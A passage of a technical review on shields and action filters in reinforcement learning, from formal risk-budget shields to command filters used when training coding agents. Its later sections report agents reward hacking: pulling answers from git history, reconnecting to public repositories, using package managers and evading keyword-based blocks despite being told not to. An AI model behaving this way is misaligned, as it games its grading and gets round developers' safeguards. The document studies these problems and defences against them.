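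The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, and it defines harm as ever entering a state labelled unsafe. It also requires the developer to know the probabilities that matter for safety, which the authors concede is a strong assumption. They add that the budgets make the learning problem larger and may slow convergence. A shield can therefore delay learning even when it doesn't lower the maximum reward the agent can reach.

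A follow-up, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), relaxes the assumption that the probabilities are known, which it describes as "seldom met in practice". The method estimates the probabilities from samples and computes a range for each one that very likely contains the true value. The shield allows exactly those policies that are safe under the worst values in the ranges. With few samples the ranges are wide, so the shield also blocks some safe policies. More data narrows the ranges and reduces these false positives. The method still needs a finite description of the safety-relevant states and a rule in temporal logic.

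### Pessimistic, optimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues study shields that use only the agent's choices so far, with no declared risk budget. They define a shield as allowing a policy if it never changes the policy's choices. A shield is strongly permissive if it allows every safe policy, and strongly safe if it makes every policy safe. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has both properties when the rule tolerates no risk. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield has both.

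The proof uses an environment with five states. The agent ends up on the left or on the right with equal probability. Each side offers a harmless action and a shortcut that always causes harm, and the limit on the probability of harm is 50%. An agent that takes the shortcut on only one side is within the limit, but one that takes it on both sides always causes harm. When the agent tries the shortcut on the left, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. Blocking the shortcut on either side interferes with a safe policy, but allowing it on both sides permits an unsafe one.

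The risk-budget shield avoids this problem because the agent has to divide its budget between left and right before it knows where it will end up.

Heck and colleagues propose three ways to handle behavior the shield doesn't observe. A pessimistic shield works as if the agent took the most dangerous actions everywhere off the observed path. It allows a risky action only after the agent has made enough safe choices to offset the risk. An optimistic shield works as if the agent took the safest actions there, and restricts the agent only once the risk along the observed path exceeds the limit. A saturated shield is safe and can't allow any more policies without becoming unsafe.

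To see how much reward each would give up in the example, suppose the shortcut adds 0.4 to the reward on the left and 0.1 on the right, and the harm doesn't reduce the reward. The best safe policy takes only the left shortcut and gains 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

| Shield | Shortcuts allowed | Highest possible chance of harm | Ceiling loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Neither | 0% | 0.20 |
| Saturated, favouring the left | Left | 50% | 0 |
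| Saturated, favouring the right | Right | 50% | 0.15 |
| Optimistic | Both | 100% | −0.05 |

The optimistic shield has a negative ceiling loss because the best policy it allows is unsafe. The two saturated shields are equally safe and neither can become more permissive, yet one loses none of the available gain and the other loses three-quarters of it. Saturation therefore doesn't guarantee a low ceiling loss, which also depends on which policies the shield allows.

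### Building a saturated shield step by step

Heck and colleagues build their shields incrementally, starting with one that allows only the safest actions. Their algorithm then goes through a log of the situations an agent faced and the choices it made. For each choice, it checks how much harm the most dangerous allowed policy could cause if the shield also permitted that choice. It adds the choice to the shield only if the risk stays within the limit. With more data, the result approaches a saturated shield.

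The order of the log affects the result. In the example, if the right shortcut comes first, the algorithm adds it and then rejects the left one, which is worth more. The authors warn that less useful choices added early can keep out better ones later. This could be a problem during training, because an agent's early choices are often poor. The shield might use up the permitted risk on actions that the trained agent would no longer choose.

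The same procedure can run while the agent acts. In this online version, the shield blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent tries it and may allow it from the next episode on. Allowing it immediately would be less restrictive, but the authors prove that updating the shield within an episode can allow unsafe policies.

They tested the shields on three small grid environments and a power-management problem, using agents with fixed behaviour. In one drone-delivery environment with a 20% risk limit, the original shield allowed 21% of the choices of an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety. The online version allowed 54%, and the version built from a log allowed 66%. With an agent that acted at random, all three allowed about 72%, so the benefit of the online and log-based versions depends heavily on the agent. These figures measure permissiveness, so they don't show how much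 reward the additional choices were worth.

The constructed shields also need more memory, because they store the choices they have allowed. In the same drone environment, the online shield used about 430 megabytes, while the simpler shields used between 1 and 14 megabytes across all the benchmarks. The online shield also handled about 700 checks a second, compared with 2,700 for the original type. Both figures would be manageable for a coding agent, whose commands often take seconds to run. But the drone environment has only 1,859 states, and a shield for a software project could have to store far more choices.

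### Applying the theory to a command line

All the guarantees above require a model of the environment and a precise safety rule. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method, but argue that a model is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the situation. For a command line, there is no complete model and usually no precise safety rule.

The state of a sandbox includes every file, every running program and anything the sandbox can reach over a network. A command can also start another program. To model the effect of `python fix.py`, the shield would have to predict what the script does, and no algorithm can do that for every script.

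A coarse abstraction wouldn't solve this. Suppose the model specifies only that a command could change any file the agent can write to, and the rule forbids destroying the source code. Under this model, any command could destroy the source code, so a shield with minimal interference would block every command, including the one that runs the tests. The developer could list commands with known effects, such as `ls`, but the result would be an ordinary allowlist.

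Researchers in other domains can simplify the environment because much of it is irrelevant to safety. Jansen and colleagues reduced a version of Pac-Man from about 10^50 states to 10^12 by leaving out the dots the player collects, which don't affect whether a ghost catches the player. Details are harder to leave out in a software project, because the harm from deleting a folder depends on its contents and the task.

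The theory fits better when the rule is narrow. For example, the rule "the agent never changes these test files" is precise, and the operating system can check every attempt to write to them without predicting what a script will do. A shield for this rule would need only a small model and would produce false positives only on tasks that require changing those files.

*ProbGuard* (2025) applies a related idea to language-model agents. It models an agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, in which each state leads to others with fixed probabilities, and intervenes when a violation becomes likely. The experiments cover embodied agents and autonomous driving, where developers can describe the relevant situations with a limited set of symbols. The Markov chain predicts what the agent usually does, whereas a formal shield accounts for everything the agent could do. The chain's predictions could become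 outdated as the agent changes during training.

A developer can still estimate ceiling loss without a model, using the share of tasks that need the blocked command, the success rate with the command and the success rate with the best detour. The last is the hardest to measure, because an agent that has never practised the detour may be bad at it. If an untrained agent's detours succeeded 20% of the time in the deletion example, the estimated loss would be 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.28 instead of 0.16. To avoid this error, the developer would need to train one agent with the filter and another without it, both for long enough to come close to their ceilings.

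## Experiments in games and control: when strict shields help and when they hurt

Researchers have often used games and simulated robots to compare agents trained with and without a shield, because training there takes little compute and a program can check every action against a model. Some shielded agents learned faster and earned more reward, while others earned less or performed worse once the researchers switched the shield off.

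### Why blocking actions can speed up learning

An untrained agent acts almost at random, so it learns little from most of its early attempts. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, argue that a shield can remove much of this waste. They call an action non-permissible if it can never lead to the best possible reward. They assume that every unsafe action ends the attempt with the lowest reward, which makes unsafe actions non-permissible too. A shield can then block all non-permissible actions, so the agent has fewer options to try while learning the same best policy.

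The argument depends on the developer's list of blocked actions. If the list includes an action that the best policy needs, the shield rules out that policy as well as the wasted actions. The analysis is also limited to deterministic environments, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues illustrate wasted exploration with an environment of three regions. Region A is harmless but leads nowhere, region B always leads to the goal, and region C occasionally leads to disaster. An agent that chooses at random enters B in only a third of its attempts. If the route to the reward is shorter in C, the agent may prefer C until it has met enough disasters to switch. Their shield requires the agent to avoid disasters and keep the goal reachable, so it blocks A and C,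 and every attempt goes through B.

They tested such shields in six grid environments where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. To build the shield, they needed to know where each move could lead, but not how likely each outcome was. In the main experiments, they trained agents for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method.

The gain was large in the Obstacle environment, where the agent can't control its movements precisely and must get past hazards to reach a goal. Without the shield, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps, so it collected rewards to learn from before it had any skill. In another environment, Avoid, the agent must reach a goal without hitting a moving robot. The unshielded agent learned to sit in a corner that the robot never visits,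 which earned it an average reward of −100, whereas the best policy earns +991.

In the Evade environment, the shield made little difference to the trained agent, though it raised the success rate of random movement from about 1% to 8%. Carr and colleagues explain that the shield often restricted nothing. When it did block a move, the agent usually had another that was just as good, or could scan to narrow down the other robot's position. The blocked moves also rarely caused a collision, so an unshielded agent was seldom penalized for making them. Carr and colleagues add that blocking such moves could in principle lower performance.

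The shields also mattered less when the task was easier to learn. When the researchers let the agent see the whole environment, it quickly found the best policy in all six environments, even without a shield.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compared shields of different strictness. In one grid, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava, earning 1 for reaching the goal and losing 1 for sliding into the lava. One shield blocked any move with more than a 1% risk of ending in lava, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Another set the limit at 0.1%. Agents with either shield earned high rewards early in training, averaged over five runs. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

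In the second grid, the agent has to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. The shield allowed no risk and was computed for an adversary that always makes the move worst for the agent. The real adversary followed a fixed patrol route, so the shield probably blocked many harmless moves. The shielded agent still learned the task quickly, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary and its reward stayed low. A shield can therefore block many harmless moves and still help, as long as it leaves the agent a way to the goal.

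### Switching the shield off

Rewards during training can make a shielded agent look better than it is. In most of these environments a collision lowers the reward, so a shield that prevents collisions raises the reward even if the agent learns nothing.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) separated what the agent had learned from what the shield did for it. They used a two-player version of Snake played in a network of corridors. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. Before the snake reaches a crossing, the shield computes, for each corridor, the risk of a collision within the next several steps and closes the corridors that are too dangerous.

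In the first experiment, a simple agent trained with the shield won 96 of 100 test games, while an agent trained without it won 54. The shielded agent's rewards were high from the first training games, before it could have learned much. The shield stayed on during the test, so the 96 wins don't measure how well the agent could play on its own.

The researchers then trained four versions of a more capable agent, based on a neural network. One had no shield, and another had a shield that blocked any move with a collision risk above 1%. The other two had "informed" shields, with risk limits of 1% and 50%, which also subtracted 100 from the agent's reward for each blocked move. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield. The table shows how many games each agent won when the rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent.

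| Training condition | Wins with the shield off | Wins with the shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% risk limit | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties, 1% risk limit | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, 50% risk limit | 741 | 925 |

The training condition hardly mattered when the shield was on, and differences of this size could easily arise by chance over 1,000 games. With the shield off, the agent trained without a shield won 172 more games than the one trained with the plain 1% shield. The shielded agent had learned to play the game but not to avoid collisions, as Alshiekh and colleagues' reasoning would predict.

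Penalties for blocked actions recovered 78 of those 172 wins. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties didn't recover more because the shield penalises a turn that might lead to a crash several moves later. An unshielded agent gets its penalty at the crash itself, which makes the danger easier to learn. The stricter of the two informed shields gave the better result here, probably because it blocked more moves, giving the agent more examples of danger.

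### Phasing a shield out

An agent can learn to do without its shield if training continues after the shield is removed. Carr and colleagues trained agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then removed it either all at once or gradually. In the gradual version, the shield was active with a probability that fell from 1 to 0, so the agent sometimes experienced the result of a forbidden action while the shield still blocked most others.

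The researchers counted safety violations over 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode, and averaged the counts across the six environments.

| Training condition | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |

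The violation count was low during the gradual switch-off partly because the shield was still active some of the time. But among the agents that lost their shield, this one also had by far the fewest violations after training, and its reward stayed close to that of the agent with a permanent shield.

The paper concludes that even an overly restrictive shield can give an agent a good start. Its experiment supports part of this conclusion by showing that an agent can keep the skills it learned behind a shield. But it doesn't show that an agent can catch up on a skill that its shield had prevented it from practising. The agent whose shield was removed earned no more than the permanently shielded agent, so either the shield had blocked nothing valuable or the agent failed to discover what it had missed.

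Another approach lets the agent try unsafe actions only in simulation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses a shield to control which actions are taken in the real system, and the data from those actions train a model of how the system behaves. The policy then trains inside this model, where nothing blocks its actions. The shield still affects training indirectly, because the model learns only from situations the shielded agent visited and is likely to be less accurate elsewhere. The paper reports high rewards and no safety violations on a set of continuous control tasks.

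### When stricter limits lower performance

Könighofer and colleagues also trained a Snake agent whose rewards favoured eating apples over attacking the other snake. All the shielded versions earned more reward during training than the unshielded one, but those with the 1% limit did slightly worse than the one with the 50% limit. The strict shield kept the snake away from an apple whenever approaching it carried even a small risk, which gave the opponent time to finish its own apples first.

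Pranger and Könighofer reported no such loss in the lava grid when they made the limit ten times stricter. The shield kept the agent further from the lava, but the agent could still reach the goal. To win by collecting apples, the Snake agent had to collect every one, so it couldn't skip an apple in a risky place. It could only wait for the risk to pass while the opponent kept eating.

#### A shield learned during training

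Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a shield alongside the agent instead of computing it from a model. The shield is a neural network, called a safety critic, that estimates the probability that an action will lead to a catastrophic failure. They train it to overestimate this probability. If the estimate for a proposed action is above a limit, the agent draws another action from its policy. After 100 attempts, it takes the least risky action it has found. The authors point out that without this cap, a critic that overestimated the risk too much could reject every action and stop training.

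The critic learns from a signal that indicates only whether a failure has occurred, so the agent has to fail a few times before the critic is useful. Even when the researchers set the permitted failure rate to zero, the agents failed quite often at first, and their failure rate dropped quickly after about 500 episodes.

They tested the method on five simulated robot tasks: two involved steering around traps, two pushing a block with a robot arm, and one walking with a four-legged robot. It reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. Its task reward was similar to or higher than that of every method they compared it with, including reinforcement learning with no safety constraint. Each result is an average over four runs.

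The authors also claim that satisfying the safety constraint "does not severely affect the convergence rate". They support this with a theorem that limits how far the agent's reward can be from the optimum after T updates. The safety constraint adds this term to the limit:

K · (λ₀ + λ₁ + … + λ_(T−1)) / (ηT), where K ≤ (1 − χ) + 4γ√(2δ) / (1 − γ)²

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight on the safety constraint at each update, χ is the permitted probability of failure, δ is the maximum size of a policy update, and γ is the discount factor. If the sum of the weights is bounded, the whole term shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so the constraint delays learning but doesn't stop the agent from approaching the optimum.

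The theorem doesn't show that the delay is small. With the values used in the experiments, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second part of the bound on K is about 5,600. Changing the permitted failure rate χ alters the bound by at most 1, so the formula for K predicts almost no difference between strict and loose limits. But in the experiments, agents with stricter limits failed less often and their task reward rose more slowly. The evidence that the slowdown isn't severe therefore comes mainly from the five robot tasks.

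#### Measuring coverage directly

A delay matters less if the agent eventually learns everything it would have learned without the shield. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, gave an agent randomly chosen target positions and measured the share it could still reach. This is close to exploration coverage, although it counts only the goals the agent reaches, not every situation it tries.

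One of their environments is a version of CartPole where a cart must move to a target position while balancing a pole. The agent makes a mistake if the pole tilts too far or the cart goes more than 2.4 metres from the centre of the track. The researchers first trained a separate safety policy only to keep the system stable. Then, while the agent learned to reach targets, the safety policy took over whenever its estimated recovery time, averaged over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes, became too long.

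An agent with no protection reached about 98% of the targets, while the protected agent reached about 70%. The protected agent made between 0 and 27 mistakes per training run of 500,000 steps. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues attribute the lower coverage to targets so close to the ends of the track that the safety policy kept the cart away from them. The targets extended to 2.16 metres on either side of the centre, so if all the missed targets were at the ends, the protected agent would have reached only those within about 1.5 metres of the centre.

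Those results came from a compromise between two limits. The safety policy took over when its estimated recovery time rose above 70 steps, and handed control back when the estimate fell below 30. The researchers also tried using a single limit for both decisions:

- With a limit of 30 steps, the agent made no mistakes in any run, but its coverage was very poor.
- With a limit of 70 steps, coverage was better, but the agent made a great many mistakes.

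The second environment was a simulated drone that had to fly to target positions without tilting too far or leaving a permitted area. The protected agent reached almost as many targets as the unprotected one and made at most 7 mistakes in a million steps, but its results varied more between runs. Using separate limits for taking over and handing back, which had worked best for the cart, made the drone less stable.

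The number of mistakes also depended heavily on the quality of the safety policy. The researchers trained four safety policies for the cart and used each in three runs with the same limits. One policy led to no mistakes in any of its runs, and the worst led to more than 25. A developer may therefore be able to reduce mistakes by improving the safety policy instead of setting stricter limits, which would reduce coverage.

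### What replaces the blocked action

Banerjee and colleagues compared two model predictive shields that use the same test to block actions but replace the blocked actions differently. The ordinary shield hands control to the cautious backup controller, while the dynamic shield uses the planner to choose a replacement, looking five steps ahead in this experiment.

They trained agents on 13 tasks, with five runs per task. In the hardest task, two thick circular walls rotate around the goal, and the robot has to pass through a small moving gap in each. The table shows four of the 13. Return is the total reward per episode at the end of training, and an episode lasts at most 500 steps.

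| Task | Return, ordinary shield | Return, dynamic shield | Interventions per episode, ordinary | Interventions per episode, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thick rotating walls, robot that can accelerate in any direction | −0.9 | 13.0 | 239.8 | 24.2 |
| Two thick rotating walls, two-wheeled robot | 8.5 | 13.0 | 106.2 | 18.4 |
| Moving obstacles, robot that can accelerate in any direction | −1.3 | 13.2 | 144.1 | 9.3 |
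| One rotating wall, robot that can accelerate in any direction | 11.6 | 11.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

When the robot tried to enter a gap in the thick walls, the ordinary shield pushed it back outside. At the end of training, the robot that could accelerate in any direction couldn't get past the first wall in most runs. In many tasks the ordinary shield intervened more often as training went on, because the agent explored less and headed straight for the goal, and the shield stopped it again. The dynamic shield moved the robot through the gap, and the agent learned from those moves. Across the eight tasks with moving objects, the dynamic shield intervened about 21 times per episode on average, and the ordinary one about 90 times.

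The replacement made no difference in the task with a single wall, where the shields rarely intervened. In a hill-climbing task, the ordinary shield did slightly better, with a return of 85.1 against 81.2.

The experiments didn't measure recovery regret, but they tested how far ahead the planner needs to look. Looking only one step ahead worked badly in the task with two thick walls. Looking nine steps ahead made the agent learn faster than looking five steps ahead, but both agents ended up with about the same performance, so a moderately good replacement was enough in this task.

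Banerjee and colleagues also trained agents with three methods that discourage violations through the training objective but never block an action. In all eight tasks with moving objects, these agents earned negative returns because they learned to stay away from the goal as well as the obstacles. Even the ordinary shield did better in each of these tasks.

In a simpler task with a fixed obstacle between the start and the goal, shielding instead reduced returns, because the other methods could already learn to get around the obstacle. Two of the methods without a shield earned returns of 33.0 and 34.1, compared with 20.2 for the dynamic shield and −1.8 for the ordinary one. However, those two methods also had about 0.9 and 6.4 safety violations per episode, respectively.

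### Why the results differ

As with ceiling loss, a shield's effect on learning depends less on how many harmless actions it blocks than on whether the agent can succeed without them. The shield designed for a worst-case adversary probably blocked many harmless moves, but it still helped because the agent could reach the goal in other ways. On the CartPole track, the safety policy blocked the only moves that would have taken the agent to some of the targets.

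Testing agents with or without the shield can change how they rank. The Snake agent trained with the plain 1% shield won about as often as the others when tested with its shield, but least often of the four when tested without it. The first result matters more to a developer who will always run the agent behind the same shield, and the second to one who will release it without the shield.

The evidence for these explanations varies in strength. Könighofer and colleagues tested the same policies with the shield on and off, and Banerjee and colleagues changed which action replaced a blocked one but kept the same test for blocking, so each study isolated a single cause. Nobody varied the availability of a detour within a single environment. The evidence that detours matter comes from comparing tasks, such as the lava grid and Snake, that also differ in other ways.

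The benefit of pruning also depends on how the agent behaves at the start of training. The agents in these experiments mostly began by acting randomly, and the one in Obstacle crashed within about a dozen steps, so a shield could remove many useless attempts. A language model has already learned many commands in earlier training, so a filter is likely to prevent fewer wasted attempts.

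## Blocked git, network and deletion commands in the training of coding agents

Developers who train coding agents block commands mostly because the answers to many training tasks are already public, and sometimes because a command could damage the environment. They seldom do it to save the agent from wasted attempts. Six projects from 2026 describe their filters in enough detail to compare. Their agents got better at their tasks with the filters in place, but none of the teams tested how well the agents could use the blocked commands afterwards.

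### How often agents look up the answer

*AuraForge*, a paper on building training tasks for secure coding, measured how often agents copy an existing solution when no filter blocks them. It tested 26 combinations of agent program and model on a benchmark where the agent adds a feature to an existing project, with access to the project's history and the internet. The prompt told the agents not to retrieve the original implementation, but they did so in 16% of 5,174 runs, and one model did so in 40% of its runs. Most found it in the git history, though some found copies on the sandbox's own disk.

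That audit involved no training, so it couldn't show whether rewards strengthen the habit. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* covers RL without the team's filter. As the agent became more capable, it learned to get the answer through various git commands, even though the team had already deleted the later commits and the links to the online copy of the project.

The AuraForge researchers didn't count installing a project's listed dependencies as retrieval. They also didn't count a plain `git log`, because a list of commit titles reveals no code until the agent opens a commit. Several training filters refuse one or both of these actions, and by this standard those refusals are false positives.

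### Six filters compared

Song and colleagues use the least restrictive filter of the six. It blocks `git log` and `git show`, which display a project's past changes, and tells the agent to use a different command or tool. The network stays open so that the agent can install packages. The same rule applied to the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and later during RL.

The Qwen team also left the network open. Before training, the team removed the project's remotes (links to online copies), branches and tags. When agents found ways to reconnect to the public project, they added a rule that blocks any tool call containing both a repository link and a network keyword such as `git` or `curl`. The agent receives a message explaining what it may not do.

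*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes isolating each container from the network but keeping the third-party packages that the agent needs to rebuild the project offline. The team also kept the git history up to the commit where the task begins and deleted all later commits.

The other two filters aimed at retrieval block both routes, git history and the network. *Agent Lightning v1.0* disabled git commands, hid the folder where git stores its history, and allowed connections only to named services. *AuraForge* supplied each project as a single commit without its earlier history, and used a command filter to block internet and package-manager commands while the agent worked. AuraForge used this set-up to collect demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, so its results don't come from RL.

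Su and Wen are the only ones of the six to focus on damage. Their agent works on files from the command line, and they remove network access and reject recursive deletion commands by matching their text.

The table applies these rules to the running example, in which the agent has to clear a stale `build` folder, install a missing package and switch to a maintenance branch.

| Project | `rm -rf build` | `pip install` | `git switch` |
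|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Runs | Runs | Fails because the team removed the branches |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Runs | Fails without a local copy of the package | Works only if the branch has no later commits |
| *Agent Lightning v1.0* | Runs | Fails unless the package server is on the list | Refused |
| *AuraForge* | Runs | Refused | Fails because there is only one commit |
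| Su and Wen | Refused | Fails without a local copy of the package | Runs |

Only Song and colleagues' filter would let an agent finish the task as it stands. Under any of the other filters, a developer could make the task solvable by preparing the sandbox with the package installed, the right branch checked out and the old files deleted. The agent could then earn the reward, but it would get no practice in installing packages, switching branches or deleting files.

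### Can an agent learn without the network?

The Qwen team objects to a complete network shutdown on the grounds that agents need a connection for legitimate work. If this means that agents can't learn to program offline, the other projects' results contradict it. The table shows scores before and after training. In the RL rows, the "before" score is from the start of RL. DeepSWE is a benchmark of long software-development tasks.

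| Agent | Limits during training | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, 32 billion parameters, RL | Two git commands refused, network open | SWE-bench Verified | 57.8% | 61.4% |
| Song and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, RL | Same | SWE-bench Verified | 27.6% | 33.4% |
| *Agent Lightning v1.0*, 9 billion parameters, RL | Git disabled, named services only | SWE-bench Verified | 41.8% | 56.4% |
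| *MiMo-V2.6*, larger model, RL | Network isolated, earlier history kept | DeepSWE | 58.4% | 72.6% |
| *MiMo-V2.6*, smaller model, RL | Same | DeepSWE | 48.7% | 65.7% |
| *AuraForge*, 4 billion parameters, fine-tuning on demonstrations | No history, internet and package commands refused | Adding features in Python, functional tests | 12.9% | 28.0% |

Readers can't use the table to rank the filters, because the projects also differ in model, tasks, budget and starting point. The 32-billion-parameter agent gained only 3.6 points during RL with an open network, but supervised fine-tuning had already raised its score from 6.2% to 57.8%. The Agent Lightning model had no supervised fine-tuning in that project, so it probably had more left to gain.

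Isolation worked for Xiaomi partly because the team put the packages in the containers in advance. Some network use is harder to prepare for. Yan and colleagues found that the verdict depends on network access in roughly 2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and on those tasks an isolated agent may get the wrong reward however well it programs.

AuraForge checks for a similar problem when it cleans leaked code out of a sandbox. It reruns the tests after each removal and keeps the removal only if the results stay the same. This protects the grading, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have used what was removed.

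The Qwen team's argument is stronger if it is about the skills an agent can practise. An isolated agent never has to choose between two versions of a package, or learn from current documentation that a function has been renamed. A higher score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't show that the agent can do these things, because the benchmark supplies a container with the project already set up. Developers who want an agent that can set up an unfamiliar project therefore have a reason to keep some network access, even if isolation doesn't lower benchmark scores.

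One reason to restrict package managers is that agents have used them to obtain a version of the project that already contained the answer, as *MiMo-V2.6* and AuraForge both report. An install command can therefore be ordinary setup or a way to look up the answer, depending on the package and version. Xiaomi's isolation blocks both, while the Qwen rule allows most install commands because they contain no repository link.

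The Qwen report doesn't specify whether its rule covers links to any repository or only to the one under repair. If it covers all of them, it blocks an agent from installing an unrelated library directly from that library's repository. Because the rule matches keywords, it can also miss a download that uses neither a listed program nor a visible link. The Agent Lightning team saw agents fetch source code with several kinds of program, which is a good reason to enforce the limit at the network instead of by checking the text of commands.

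The Qwen team inspected attempts by hand and concluded that its rule had "effectively eliminated" reward hacking, but gave no count. Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of attempts throughout RL, which excludes any hacking its checks missed. The AuraForge audit's 16% isn't a fair baseline for either approach because the audit involved other models and tasks.

### Can a developer keep part of the history?

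*AuraForge* deleted the whole git history after hiding part of it had failed. It calls selective blocking infeasible because of how its tasks are made. Each task removes a working feature from a project and asks the agent to rebuild it. Several developers may have written and revised that feature over many commits, so pieces of the answer are scattered throughout the project's history.

For an ordinary bug report, the fix comes after the task's starting commit, so a developer can delete the later commits and keep the rest, as Xiaomi did. The agent can still look up when and why a line changed, as programmers often do.

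Deleting later commits doesn't work for every repair task, though. *Agent Lightning v1.0* takes its tasks from SWE-smith, a dataset made by deliberately adding bugs to working projects. The correct code is older than the bug, so it could remain in the git history even after later commits are deleted. Disabling git is therefore easier to justify for these tasks than for bugs that real programmers reported and later fixed.

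Xiaomi's low rate of confirmed hacking suggests that earlier history can be safe to keep, but any of several other measures could account for much of that low rate. The team isolated the network, removed leftover build files, and gave attempts with confirmed hacking a reward of zero. Before training, it also had a separate agent search the sandboxes for ways to cheat. The agent found many that the team hadn't seen, and the team repeated the search and clean-up until it found no more.

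The Qwen team deleted the later commits from the git history, but the network was open, so agents could try to download them again. Xiaomi could leave git more useful because its network was closed. A developer who allows both git and network access needs another way to tell a lookup from ordinary work, such as the Qwen rule.

Closing both routes doesn't remove every copy of the answer. AuraForge builds each sandbox from the finished project so that its packages install correctly, and only then removes the feature. Copies of the finished code can survive in build folders, caches and installed packages. In an extreme case, the package manager pip contains its own copy of `requests`, a popular Python library for web access, so the only way to hide a fix to `requests` is to delete pip. AuraForge allows this if the tests don't need pip. The agent then couldn't use pip to install anything, even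 on an open network.

These cases suggest that the two teams disagree less than they seem to. AuraForge's result applies to tasks whose answers lie in the past, while the Qwen argument applies to agents that must learn to set up their own environment. If a training set contains both kinds of task, a single rule will be too strict for some or too loose for others.

### What happened when one agent got git back

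Song and colleagues ran the most direct test of a blocked command. They trained a 32-billion-parameter agent with `git log` and `git show` blocked, then tested it on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, both with the commands blocked and with them allowed. They tested the version trained only on demonstrations and the version after RL. They also looked for attempts in which the agent used git to search for the solution, which they call git hacking.

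| Agent | Success, commands refused | Success, commands allowed | Attempts with git hacking | Success in those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.8% | 57.0% | 51 | 56.8% |
| After RL | 61.4% | 58.4% | 28 | 57.1% |

Allowing the commands lowered the supervised agent's score by 4 tasks and the score of the agent after RL by 15. The researchers say the agent never learned to exploit git because the filter had stopped it throughout training, so when it tries at test time, it does so badly and would have done better to debug the code normally.

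The figures give this explanation only limited support. After RL, the agent solved 16 of the 28 tasks in which it tried git hacking. Solving all 28 without git would have added 12 tasks, leaving 3 of the 15 unexplained. Solving them at its usual rate of 61.4% would have added about one. Its success rate on the other 472 tasks was about 58.5%, so most of the decline probably happened in attempts where the researchers found no hacking.

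Chance could account for much of the difference. At the settings used, the agent's result on many tasks varies from one attempt to the next. It solved 76.2% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 61.4% in a single attempt. If about 100 of the 500 results changed by chance between the two tests, the total would typically shift by about 10 tasks in either direction. A drop of 15 wouldn't be very surprising, and a drop of 4 would be well within normal variation. Song and colleagues report one score for each condition, with no repeats.

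Git may also have distracted the agent. Reading old commits uses up turns and fills the model's context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. The agent had fewer turns to spare after RL, when its attempts most often lasted 120 to 140 of the 150 permitted turns, whereas the supervised agent tended to finish earlier. That would fit the larger drop after RL. Testing this idea would require comparing how many turns the agent spent on git in the tasks it no longer solved and the tasks it still solved.

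There may also have been little to find. If the history in the test containers no longer included the fixes, even a skilled search would have failed.

The drop, whatever its cause, doesn't measure how well the agent can use git for legitimate work. The benchmark asks for a patch that makes the tests pass, and the agent solved most tasks without looking at history, so an agent could score 61.4% with very poor git skills. A test of those skills would need tasks where history matters, such as finding the commit that introduced a bug, restoring a file that someone deleted by mistake, or moving a fix to an older branch.

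The comparison also varies only the test conditions. Both versions of the agent trained behind the same filter, so neither shows how an agent trained with git would perform. The existing figures are compatible with such an agent scoring 65% with git allowed, which would mean that Song and colleagues' filter had reduced capability, or 61%, which would mean that it had not done so on this benchmark.

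The result is still encouraging for developers worried about cheating. The agent didn't gain from a possible shortcut when the filter was removed, and it tried git hacking in 28 attempts after RL, compared with 51 before.

### Longer attempts behind a filter

A filter could also hold an agent back more generally, by ending attempts early or discouraging exploration. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* offers some evidence against this for a narrow filter. During RL, the agent's average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns even though the blocker refused some of its commands. The reward didn't directly favour longer attempts, and the team penalised those that ran past the maximum number of turns.

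Song and colleagues' agent changed in a similar way. During RL, its attempts became longer, and it ran commands and edited files more often. The two git commands were blocked throughout.

But more turns don't always mean more skill. When Song and colleagues gave their agent a tool for navigating code and trained it further, the average attempt fell from 111 turns to 92 while the success rate barely changed, going from 61.4% to 61.0%. *MiMo-V2.6* describes training its smaller model on coding tasks with and without a grader that compares the quality of successful attempts. Without the grader, attempts quickly grew longer and more of them reached the length limit, which made it hard to keep improving the pass rate. With the grader, the number of turns stayed roughly stable and the pass rate kept rising.

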